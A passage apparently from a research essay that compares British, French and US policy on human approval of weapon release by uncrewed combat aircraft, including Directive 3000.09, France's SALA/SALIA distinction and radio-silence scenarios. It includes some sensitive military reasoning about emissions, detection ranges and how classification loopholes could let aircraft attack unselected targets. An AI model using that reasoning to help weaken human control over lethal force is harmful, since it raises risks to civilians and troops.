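British work on uncrewed combat aircraft has since moved towards aircraft that fly with crewed fighters. In September 2025 BAE and QinetiQ, a British defence technology company, announced that they had tested controlling uncrewed aircraft from a Typhoon under a project called Hera. Jennings, in *BAE Systems, QinetiQ test Eurofighter's control of UAVs*, reported that all the tests were simulated, with support from the ministry. The companies expected live trials in 2026 if discussions with the customer went well. The results will inform the design of "Tier 2" aircraft, the middle of three Royal Air Force categories, which covers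 aircraft whose loss it can accept.

The tests covered connections, the pilot's controls and "goal-based autonomy", in which the pilot sets a goal and the software works out how to reach it. BAE's announcement, as Jennings quotes it, puts the crewed aircraft in control of the uncrewed ones but does not mention approving an attack. An aircraft with this kind of autonomy would probably meet the ministry's 2024 description of an autonomous system. Arming it would then raise the question Watts asked about the Switchblade, because the 2022 air power doctrine rules out "armed autonomous aircraft systems".

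A nearby pilot would have the advantage of a short link, but the simulated links included Link 16, on which the stealthy F-22 does not transmit. A Typhoon is also much easier to detect than Taranis, so its pilot would have to stay further from the missile sites than a stealthy uncrewed aircraft would. Hera may show how a pilot can direct several aircraft, but not how an aircraft that avoids transmitting would get the pilot's consent to release a weapon.

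BAE described its current approach to authorization in September 2026 in *Why military autonomy should think like a brain, not a black box*, by Robert Merryweather, its group technology director. Merryweather begins with an imagined team of drones that has found its target and planned the strike, then stopped because a person must make the next decision. He proposes a separate layer of software with fixed rules that would check every action the other software proposes against human authorization, the rules of engagement and geographical limits before the aircraft carries it out.

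This is a better safeguard than relying on the target-recognition software to limit its own actions, because engineers can test fixed rules more thoroughly than software that has learned from data. Merryweather is writing a general article for customers, though, and does not describe a particular aircraft or say what the drones would do if nobody answered. He wants to leave "the right decisions in human hands" but does not list them. The check would confirm that an authorization exists, but unless designers made each one expire, an approval from before take-off would pass as easily as one that arrived a second before release.

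## French policy after nEUROn

nEUROn's developers reserved authorization to fire for the operators on the ground, but that was a design rule for one demonstrator. France set out its general policy later, in a minister's speech of 2019 and an ethics committee's opinion of 2021. Neither requires a person to approve each target.

### The minister's speech of 2019

Florence Parly, then armed forces minister, spoke about military artificial intelligence at Saclay on 5 April 2019. In *Intelligence artificielle et défense* (Parly, 2019), she described "killer robots" as weapons that could act without human supervision, change the mission people had given them or assign themselves new missions. She said that no such weapon existed on any battlefield and that France would not deploy one.

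In an English-language article that December, Parly (2019) wrote that France refused to let a fully autonomous machine, outside all human control, take "the decision of life or death". An aircraft that picks its own target within limits set by people is still under some human control, so her statement does not clearly cover it.

Parly's positive commitments were respect for international law, "sufficient" human control and the permanent responsibility of commanders. She did not define "sufficient". She said that every weapon, however autonomous, would remain subordinate to human command, and that people would have to define and validate its rules of operation, use and engagement. People can do all of this before take-off. In 2014 Lord Astor had stated a stricter British position, that a person authorized every weapon release.

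### The weapons France rejects and those it accepts

Parly also announced a permanent ethics committee, the Comité d'éthique de la défense. Its 18 members included retired generals, serving officers, academics and an aerospace engineer. In January 2020 she asked it about autonomous weapons. Its answer in April 2021, *Avis sur l'intégration de l'autonomie dans les systèmes d'armes létaux*, separates two categories.

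The committee calls the first kind SALA, the French abbreviation for lethal autonomous weapon systems. Such a weapon is programmed to be able to change its own operating rules, especially for engaging targets, beyond the framework people set. It can then use those rules to calculate a decision to act without a commander assessing the situation.

A SALIA is a lethal weapon system that includes some autonomy. A commander who has assessed the situation may assign it critical tasks, such as identifying, classifying and engaging targets, for a limited time and in a limited area. The design must also prevent commanders from giving up their duties to assess the situation and report on what happened.

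The committee rejected SALA. It argued that these weapons would break the chain of command, conflict with the constitutional principle that the state must be free to direct its armed forces, and offer no assurance of compliance with the laws of war. It wanted France to refuse to use, manufacture or export them. It accepted SALIA under conditions, partly because they could help French forces penetrate strong defences, which was the purpose of nEUROn.

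Under French definitions, a weapon can find and attack a target by itself and still belong to the category that France accepts. The committee acknowledged that French definitions of full autonomy describe an extreme case. In 2020, two members of parliament, Claude de Ganay and Fabien Gouttefarde, had used a simpler test, which was whether a weapon can choose and engage a target without human intervention in a changing environment. An armed nEUROn without the approval step would probably meet that test but would not be a SALA. The committee also acknowledged, in an annex to its opinion, that the International Committee of the Red Cross treats as "autonomous" some weapons that are "semi-autonomous" under French definitions.

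The French scheme has the same weakness as the British definition of 2017. But it still regulates weapons that select targets, since the committee wrote most of its recommendations for them.

The committee thought a commander might, in exceptional cases, gain an advantage by letting a weapon go beyond its limits. It therefore wanted technical or organisational barriers to prevent this and keep the two categories apart.

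According to ActuIA, a French news site on artificial intelligence, the ministry promised to study the opinion carefully. It also condemned weapons that can change their rules for using lethal force beyond the initial framework, a description close to the committee's definition of such weapons. The opinion does not bind the armed forces.

### The five conditions

The committee grouped its safeguards under five words that begin with C in French:

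- Command: commanders keep an unbroken chain of responsibility and control, and give every mission a goal, limits of place and time, constraints and rules of engagement.
- Risk control: engineers and the armed forces analyse the risks, validate the weapon before service and learn from its use.
- Compliance: lawyers review the weapon throughout its life, including after upgrades.
- Knowledge: operators and commanders train to understand what the weapon can and cannot do, and senior officials learn about the ethical issues.
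- Confidence: specialists test and approve the critical automated functions, and France keeps control of the hardware and software inside them.

Several recommendations add detail to the first condition. Only the chain of command may change a mission's objectives or cancel the mission. Commanders must explicitly approve any new framework, however urgent the situation. People must also be able to control how the weapon is used, with an emergency shutdown where appropriate.

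### A nEUROn-type attack with the link cut before release

The committee examined no individual weapon, so the following example is an interpretation. In a hypothetical mission, planners choose a search zone and a class of target, such as missile launchers. The aircraft recognises a launcher, which the Italian trials suggest nEUROn could do, and sends an image. The operator approves the attack, and the aircraft stops transmitting before it releases the bomb.

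Under the definition from the French military's joint doctrine centre, which the committee annexed, a semi-autonomous system may deliberately stop communicating to avoid detection, even until the mission is complete. If the link fails by accident, the system must keep strictly to the last mission framework it received, which can include returning or waiting for contact once it has finished the mission.

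The accidental case is close to the option Dave Lanham called "continue the mission". The targets the aircraft could attack would again depend on how commanders had written the last framework.

The table compares a case in which people approve a specific target with one in which they approve only the zone and the class of target, and the software finds a launcher during communications silence.

| French requirement | Person approves this launcher, then silence | Person approves zone and class only, then silence |
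|---|---|---|
| A commander assesses the situation | Yes, from the image | Only in advance, without seeing the launcher |
| The mission has limits of place and time | Yes, if the approval expires | Yes, and these limits do most of the work |
| Only commanders can change the framework | Met if the aircraft gives up when the launcher leaves the zone | The same |
| People can follow the mission and intervene | In part: they can send a cancellation but get no confirmation | In part: they also do not know which target to cancel |
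| Someone reports what happened | After contact returns | After contact returns |
| Likely category | Accepted, under conditions | Accepted in principle, under stricter scrutiny |

The first case fits French policy well. The committee classed software that only helps a person decide on an attack as a decision aid and excluded such aids from its opinion. On that reading, nEUROn's recognition software might not have been subject to the special conditions as long as an operator approved every attack.

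The second case is harder to judge. The committee allowed commanders to assign engagement to a machine, but it also said it was fair to ask whether targeting and opening fire are special functions. It answered with a risk analysis and did not prohibit either one. A French government could therefore accept or refuse the second attack without contradicting the opinion. British officials reached much the same position by a different route.

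The doctrine centre's strict limits in space and time for each mission would go beyond nEUROn's published design, which includes no expiry time for approvals. The limits would also have to hold when the target moves. If a launcher drives 200 metres outside the zone and the software extends the zone to follow it, the aircraft is doing what the committee wanted to prevent. It has to either let the launcher go or break radio silence to ask for permission.

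The committee's recommendations on supervision fit a radio-silent aircraft least well. The committee wanted operators to have enough information to follow the mission, predict what the weapon would do next and intervene. It suggested measures such as permanent communication, tracking the weapon's position and self-destruction after a lost link. An aircraft that isn't transmitting can't provide the first two. The third would destroy it every time it went silent, unless the software could distinguish deliberate silence from a failure. These measures were examples, not requirements, so a designer could choose others, such as an order that the aircraft receives without replying.

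### A later opinion ties human decisions to context

The committee returned to the subject after the ministry created its artificial intelligence agency in May 2024. In *Avis sur l'usage des technologies d'intelligence artificielle par les forces armées*, it wrote that human decisions in the use of AI systems must depend on the context, including how hostile the environment is, and must remain subordinate to the commander's assessment of the situation.

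The committee also recommended that commanders be able to vary how much of a function they automate. This resembles the British idea of "context-appropriate" involvement and the "variable autonomy" that Christopher Allam had described for Taranis. A commander could use this recommendation to justify allowing more autonomy over heavily defended territory, where an aircraft has the strongest reason to avoid transmitting. As a safeguard, the committee said that people should decide at the level best placed to assess the situation, which could be a fighter crew, but must then report to higher authority.

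### The combat drone for the Rafale F5

France and Britain never built the aircraft they had studied together, and France turned to a national project. European Security & Defence's *France launches UCAV programme* (2024) reported that Sébastien Lecornu, then armed forces minister, announced a stealthy combat drone at Saint-Dizier air base on 8 October 2024. The drone was to join the F5, a future version of the Rafale fighter, after 2030. Newsbomb's *Αλλάζουν οι όροι μάχης* quotes Éric Trappier, Dassault's chief executive, as saying that it would contribute to French air superiority by 2033.

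Dassault Aviation (2024) promised that the combat drone meant to fight alongside the Rafale would draw on nEUROn and have stealth technologies, an internal payload and "autonomous control (with man-in-the-loop)". That phrase applies human involvement to control and does not mention weapons, so it is weaker than nEUROn's explicit rule on authorization to fire. Dassault also did not say where the person would sit. The War Zone's *Stealthy Uncrewed Combat Air Vehicle To Work Alongside Future French Rafale Fighters* identifies the person as the Rafale's pilot, a reasonable inference because the two aircraft are meant to operate together.

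### How a nearby fighter changes the link

At the same data rate and with the same antennas, a drone that sends an image to a Rafale 50 kilometres away needs one eighty-first of the power it would need to reach a ground station 450 kilometres away. An enemy receiver would have to be nine times closer to detect the transmission.

But a Rafale, like a Typhoon, may not be able to follow a stealthy drone that closely. If a radar detects the Rafale at 200 kilometres and the drone at 50, the Rafale has to stay about 150 kilometres behind when the drone is 50 kilometres from the radar. As in the X-45 example, a link of that length needs a ninth of the ground station's power, and an enemy receiver can detect it from only a third as far away. This is a real improvement, but much smaller than if the Rafale could fly close to the drone.

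The Rafale could come closer by flying low. At an altitude of 100 metres it stays below the horizon of a ground radar with a 20-metre mast until they are about 60 kilometres apart. It could still receive signals from a drone more than 400 kilometres away at an altitude of 10 kilometres. But flying low burns more fuel and does not hide the Rafale from a radar aircraft. The drone would also have to aim its signal downwards, where receivers on the ground might pick it up.

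A fighter that stays behind the drone also lets the drone aim a narrow beam backwards, away from the defences ahead. The two aircraft can do without a geostationary satellite, which is about 36,000 kilometres away, 240 times as far as the Rafale in this example. The shorter link is also harder to jam. Moving the sender from 300 to 150 kilometres away makes the answer's signal four times stronger at the drone, so a jammer needs four times the power to block it.

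A narrow beam works only if the drone knows where to point it. The Rafale could fly an agreed patrol pattern or broadcast its position, but a broadcast would reveal the Rafale to the enemy. Replying to the drone carries a similar risk. A ground station far from the front can transmit with little risk, but a fighter crew near enemy missiles must limit its emissions. Approval from the cockpit therefore reduces the drone's exposure but gives the air force a second aircraft to hide. If the enemy shoots the Rafale down, or it turns back for fuel, the drone also loses the crew that approves its strikes.

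Clubic's *Nouvel exploit français avec un drone qui détecte un radar lointain* (2026) describes a test that year in which a drone from the French company Harmattan AI located an air defence radar from tens of kilometres away by detecting its signals. The drone sent the position to a Rafale F4, which simulated a strike. The person who decided to attack was in the aircraft that would fire, so no approval had to be sent by radio. The drone had only to report a position, which takes far less data than an image. However, the Rafale must get close enough to hit the target with its own weapon, whereas the stealthy drone is supposed to carry weapons so that the Rafale can stay back.

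### What approval adds to the pilot's work

A Rafale pilot would have to judge infrared images while flying, watching for missiles and keeping track of other aircraft. At 30 seconds each, the 12 images in the earlier search-zone example would take the pilot six minutes, during which an aircraft flying at 200 metres per second covers 72 kilometres. A second drone could double the work. In a two-seat Rafale, the second crew member could judge the images instead.

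The committee's 2021 opinion warned that people who work with automated systems may lose the ability to question the systems' suggestions, and advised against treating a human as a last resort who can take over in any situation. Under this kind of pressure, a pilot who approves a target in a few seconds satisfies a rule that requires a person in the loop, but may add little to the software's assessment. The later opinion recommended studies of how people use such systems in real operating conditions, including degraded ones. A trial of cockpit approval would need to include jamming, false targets and threats to the Rafale.

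The crew might also have useful evidence. If the fighter's own receivers detect a radar where the drone reports a launcher, the pilot has two independent signs that the target is real.

In October 2026 the air force described how crews would work with companion drones in general. According to BuzzArena's *Le Rafale ne combattra plus seul*, the crew would lead the mission and give high-level orders, while software handled part of the drone's route and actions. This description leaves open whether the crew must approve each target. A pilot who orders an attack on a launcher seen in an image approves that target, but an order to destroy all the launchers in a valley specifies only an area and a type of target. French policy could allow both kinds of order.

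### Status and funding in 2025 and 2026

The project has moved slowly since the announcement. Aerospatium's *Drone ailier du Rafale F5* reported in 2024 that the ministry had placed its first orders a few weeks earlier. The draft 2025 budget then added €51 million for the work, according to BuzzArena's *Rafale F5*. But on 1 July 2026 Trappier complained to French senators that the state had still not launched the full programme.

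BuzzArena also reported that an update to France's military spending law aims for a demonstrator of the stealthy drone by 2035, but does not promise an operational fleet by then. In 2024, Trappier had given a date of 2033 for an aircraft at a later stage of development. General Jérôme Bellanger, the head of the air force, admitted that France was behind the United States, Australia, China and Britain. Patrick Pailloux, the head of defence procurement, told the Senate that the spending plan did not include money to start developing new companion drones.

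France is also looking for a cheaper aircraft. In June 2026 the DGA, the procurement agency, asked companies to propose reusable drones that can fly faster than Mach 0.8, operate 1,000 kilometres from base and carry about 500 kilograms. Foreign suppliers may take part, but France wants to keep control of the software, weapons and data exchanged with the Rafale, BuzzArena reported in October. The Rafale's F5 version will have a new high-speed datalink to other aircraft.

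The air force plans to fly a Rafale with a combat drone in 2028, possibly one bought or rented only for the trial. It wants to learn how a crew commands a drone, receives its data and divides up the work. The published requirements cover speed, range and payload but not radar signature. The trial could therefore show whether a pilot has time to approve an attack, but it may not test whether a drone can transmit the request for approval without being detected.

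## United States policy after the X-45A and X-47B

The X-45A programme set its own requirement that an operator consent to each attack. The Pentagon had no general policy on autonomy in weapons until November 2012, seven years after the aircraft's last flight. It then issued Directive 3000.09, an internal order that applies to the armed forces and all defence agencies.

The directive classifies weapons by whether a person or the weapon itself selects the target. Most weapons that select their own targets need the approval of three senior officials, but the directive does not require a person to approve each attack.

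### Who selects the target

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". "Engage" here means attack. The definition includes weapons with an operator on the loop, meaning a person who watches the weapon and can stop it.

A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Its software may search for and identify possible targets, rank the ones the operator has selected, choose when to fire and guide the weapon to its target. The category includes homing missiles that find their target after launch, provided crews use them in a way that makes the selected target the only one the missile is likely to detect.

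Under this test, the X-45A's bomb drop in April 2004 was semi-autonomous because the operator had confirmed the target. How the aircraft flies does not affect the category. The X-47B flew and landed by itself, but the directive did not apply to it because it was unarmed.

The Pentagon reissued the directive on 25 January 2023. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) keeps both definitions almost word for word and adds one for "specific target group". The group must be discrete, such as a particular formation of tanks or flight of aircraft, rather than a general class of targets or a particular model of tank.

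The 2012 text did not define the phrase, so a developer could have argued that "all launchers of this type" was a group an operator had selected, but that argument no longer works. British and French policy do not draw this line. A weapon that attacks any launcher it finds inside an approved zone is an autonomous weapon under the American scheme, but under the French scheme it can belong to the accepted category of systems with some autonomy.

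### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Both versions require designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Neither glossary defines the phrase. Reviewers of a new autonomous weapon check that people can exercise this judgement "in the envisioned planning and employment processes for the weapon", so some of it can take place before take-off.

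Officers have misread the policy. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said that a person had to authorize the engagement at some point in the decision cycle. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, quotes him and calls this "simply wrong". Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's office for emerging capabilities policy, confirmed CSIS's reading when the revised text came out, telling reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

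The directive still limits designers. Testers have to show that a weapon works against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. The weapon must also complete its attack within the time and, since 2023, the geographic area that the commander intended. If it cannot, it has to end the attack or obtain further input from an operator. A stealthy aircraft under strict emissions control would normally have to end the attack.

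### The 2012 rule on lost communications

The 2012 directive addressed the loss of communications that had worried the X-45A's planners. It required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, with "degraded or lost communications", the system would not "autonomously select and engage" targets that "have not been previously selected by an authorized human operator".

This rule still allowed all three of Dave Lanham's options for an X-45 that lost its link, but an aircraft that continued its mission could attack only a target someone had already chosen.

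The rule was a condition for avoiding the senior review, not an absolute ban. A developer who wanted an aircraft to select new targets after losing contact could have asked the senior officials to approve an exception.

The 2023 text omits this rule without giving a reason, but other provisions have much of the same effect. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from the senior review only if it has no mode in which it is intended to act as an autonomous weapon. An aircraft programmed to pick its own targets after losing its link has such a mode, so it needs the review. The text also treats jamming and degraded communications as causes of failure, and requires designers to reduce the chance that a failure leads to an unintended attack.

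The change still removed some protection. The old sentence specified what an aircraft must not do when its link failed, whatever its intended modes were. Under the new text, an unplanned attack after a lost link falls under the general rules on failures, which are less exact. The department also added in 2023 that minimizing failures "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". A programme manager could cite that passage to argue against an aircraft designed to return to base whenever its link is jammed.

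Opinions differed on how much the revision changed. Horowitz called it "not a major policy change", and Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that it did not radically change the policy, but considered both versions inadequate. Paul Scharre (2023), who had led the working group that drafted the original, described the revision in *NOTEWORTHY* as the first major update since 2012. GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical standards, lists a May 2017 edition whose opening lines match those of the 2012 original.

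### What the senior review involves

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval twice. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it before formal development. The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the vice chairman must all approve it before the armed forces put it into operational use.

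Before development, these officials verify that:

- people can exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force
- the weapon will keep its attacks within the intended time and area
- the target selection method and the plan for using the weapon account for risks to people and objects that are not targets
- the design limits failures and their consequences
- there are plans for realistic testing, including against enemy interference
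- lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

Before fielding, they look for evidence from tests and training that the weapon meets these standards in practice.

Some weapons are exempt from the review, mainly those that defend people or equipment under an operator's supervision. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 policy did not allow the legal review to be waived. The 2023 waiver clause lacks that exception, but a separate passage still makes each service responsible for legal reviews of its weapons.

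Outsiders can barely judge how well the senior review works. Human Rights Watch cited a 2019 finding by the Congressional Research Service that no weapon was known to have gone through it. At a briefing in January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to tell campaigners whether any had. A lack of reviews could mean the services built no autonomous weapons outside the exemptions, or that they classified borderline designs as semi-autonomous. Human Rights Watch also asked who decides whether a weapon needs the review. Under the 2023 text, the service that owns the weapon submits it, and a working group of officials advises when a service asks.

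### The X-45A attack in three variants

In DARPA's planned X-45A attack, the aircraft would detect a radar, send a picture of the site and strike after mission control authorized it. The X-45A would probably not have needed the senior review, which comes before formal development and again before operational use, because the directive does not count tests and experiments as operational use. The table therefore applies the 2023 rules to a hypothetical armed successor that uses the same sequence.

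| Variant | Who selected the target? | Category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator approves the target over a live link | The operator, during the mission | Semi-autonomous | No, if the aircraft has no autonomous mode |
| Operator chooses the target, then the aircraft goes silent | The operator, beforehand | Semi-autonomous | No, on the same condition |
| Aircraft finds a new threat during silence and attacks it | The software | Autonomous | Yes, before development and again before fielding |

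With a live link, the operator selects an individual target from the picture, and the software may do nearly everything else. The condition about modes matters here because the X-45A had a timed setting that gave the pilot only a veto. If its successor used that setting for weapon release, it would need the senior review even if pilots always chose the setting that asked for permission.

If the operator chooses the target before communications stop, the aircraft needs no link to release its weapon. The 2012 rule would also have permitted this, since it barred only attacks on targets that nobody had previously selected. An attack on a fixed radar site at known coordinates is a clear example.

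A launcher that can drive away is a harder case, because the software has to find the same vehicle again, and this quickly becomes more difficult. The earlier illustration assumed a search zone with 200 harmless vehicles in 100 square kilometres and a 5 per cent error rate. One minute after the operator last saw it, a launcher driving at 30 kilometres an hour is within 500 metres of its old position. A circle of that radius contains one or two other vehicles on average, and the software would mistake an average of 0.08 of them for launchers. After five minutes the radius is 2.5 kilometres, and the circle contains about 39 other vehicles, of which the software would mistake about two for launchers.

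At that point the aircraft is choosing among several candidates, although a person selected a launcher. The developer could still describe the weapon as semi-autonomous, because the category depends on what the weapon is intended to do. The main safeguard would then be the requirement to finish the engagement within an intended time and area. A programme could meet it by making each approval expire after a minute or two.

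The clearest case of an autonomous weapon is an aircraft designed to attack a new threat that it finds while its operator link is silent, because nobody selected that target. DARPA's 1998 idea of "prior consent" to attacks on pop-up threats would not change this classification, because consenting to attacks on a type of radar does not select a specific target or group of targets.

In 2023 the department added an exemption from the review for supervised autonomous weapons that attack equipment to defend uncrewed vehicles already deployed on operations. A developer would be stretching this exemption a long way by claiming self-defence for a mission whose purpose is to attack air defences, even though a missile site that threatens the aircraft is equipment and destroying it protects the aircraft.

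The exemption also requires an operator who can step in and end the attack. He can do that only if he knows an attack is under way, which he cannot learn from an aircraft that is not transmitting. An aircraft that sent him a picture and waited 30 seconds for a veto would transmit just as much as one that asked for permission. Supervised autonomy therefore reduces a stealthy aircraft's emissions only if the operator sees less than he would need to give consent.

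### The update ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered a new version of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and required a review every year. No public report of a new text had come to light by early December 2026. The Pentagon may have issued one without announcing it, so the 2023 version is the latest known text but may no longer be in force.

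The memorandum contains arguments for both looser and tighter rules. It calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of artificial intelligence, which a new directive could do by shortening the review. But it also says such systems must be controllable, which it defines as being able to monitor their operation and results and correct them as needed. Nobody can monitor an aircraft that isn't transmitting. If the Pentagon applied this definition strictly to each attack, it would rule out the new-threat variant and cast doubt on the attack against a target chosen before the aircraft stopped transmitting. If officials may check the results after the aircraft returns, the definition changes little.

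Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the order. He worried that a rushed update would weaken the testing and the limits on time and place, and he asked for answers by 26 June. He also warned that an enemy could trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing American troops or local civilians, so that an ally would restrict American use of its bases or airspace. The X-45 officials had not discussed this danger in public. An enemy could, for example, place a decoy that imitates a missile launcher's radar beside an inhabited building. An operator with a good picture might notice the building, but software that checks only the radar signal would not.

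DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) called the department "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive to specific weapons.

Noah Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the definitions, on which people still disagree. The three variants support a modest change of this kind, because the present definitions classify all three but do not settle how long an operator's selection of a moving target remains valid.

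Other decisions in 2026 also favoured fewer restraints. In January Hegseth ordered a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The department then took coercive measures against Anthropic, an AI company that had refused to remove safeguards against its models' use in fully autonomous weapons. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up drone adoption. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported a target of October 2027 for its first operations. The command's mission statement stresses cheap uncrewed systems in large numbers, which are less likely than a stealthy jet to depend on radio silence.

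### Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The aircraft closest to the X-45A's original purpose are now the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that the Air Force and Navy want to fly with crewed fighters. The Air Force's first two prototypes, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, first flew in August and October 2025. Those flights tested the aircraft and their flight software, and they reveal little about how a pilot would approve an attack.

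In June 2026 a Pentagon official gave an assurance that covers everything the department operates, including these aircraft. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, quotes the official as saying that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official added that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

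The official's statement is stricter than the directive, which permits autonomous weapons after a review. It describes the department's current practice, and the official did not define "critical operational decisions". The term could mean the order to start a mission or the release of each missile.

The same report gives a reason to be cautious about the word "always". In April the Pentagon had revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change. The new text describes a future move from systems in which a person initiates actions to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not supply them.

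For a fighter pilot who commands such an aircraft, the wording of the order would decide the category.

| Pilot's order | Category under the 2023 directive | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Attack that aircraft | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Attack that flight of four aircraft | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Attack any fighter of this type in this area | Autonomous | Yes |
| Shoot down missiles aimed at my aircraft, unless I stop you | Autonomous, with supervision | No, as local defence of a crewed aircraft |

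As with the X-45A, the answers about review assume that the aircraft has no other mode that would require review. In the second order, the pilot selects the four-aircraft flight once, and the semi-autonomous category then allows the software to decide which aircraft to shoot first and when to fire each missile. If a fifth aircraft joins the formation, attacking it would go beyond what the pilot selected, so a drone that cannot tell it from the original four would have to ask the pilot or hold its fire.

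The last order needs no senior review because the department widened the exemption for defence. In 2012 the exemption covered weapons aboard the crewed platform they protected. The 2023 version also covers networked defence, so a drone can protect a fighter some distance away. The department probably made the change because a missile fired from 50 kilometres away could arrive as quickly as the pilot's answer over the slow link in the earlier example.

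The X-45A's operators followed a stricter standard than the directive requires for these orders. The operator gave three separate commands for the single bomb dropped in April 2004. In the final mission of 2005, the pilot authorized the attack in flight, although selecting the radars before take-off would have been enough under the directive. The operator of a Collaborative Combat Aircraft could meet the directive by giving a single order before the aircraft went silent, even if it fired several missiles on that order.

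X-45 officials also said openly that they might relax their promise once the aircraft had proved trustworthy. The 2026 assurance has no such condition, but the doctrine points toward a similar relaxation and gives the speed of war as the reason.
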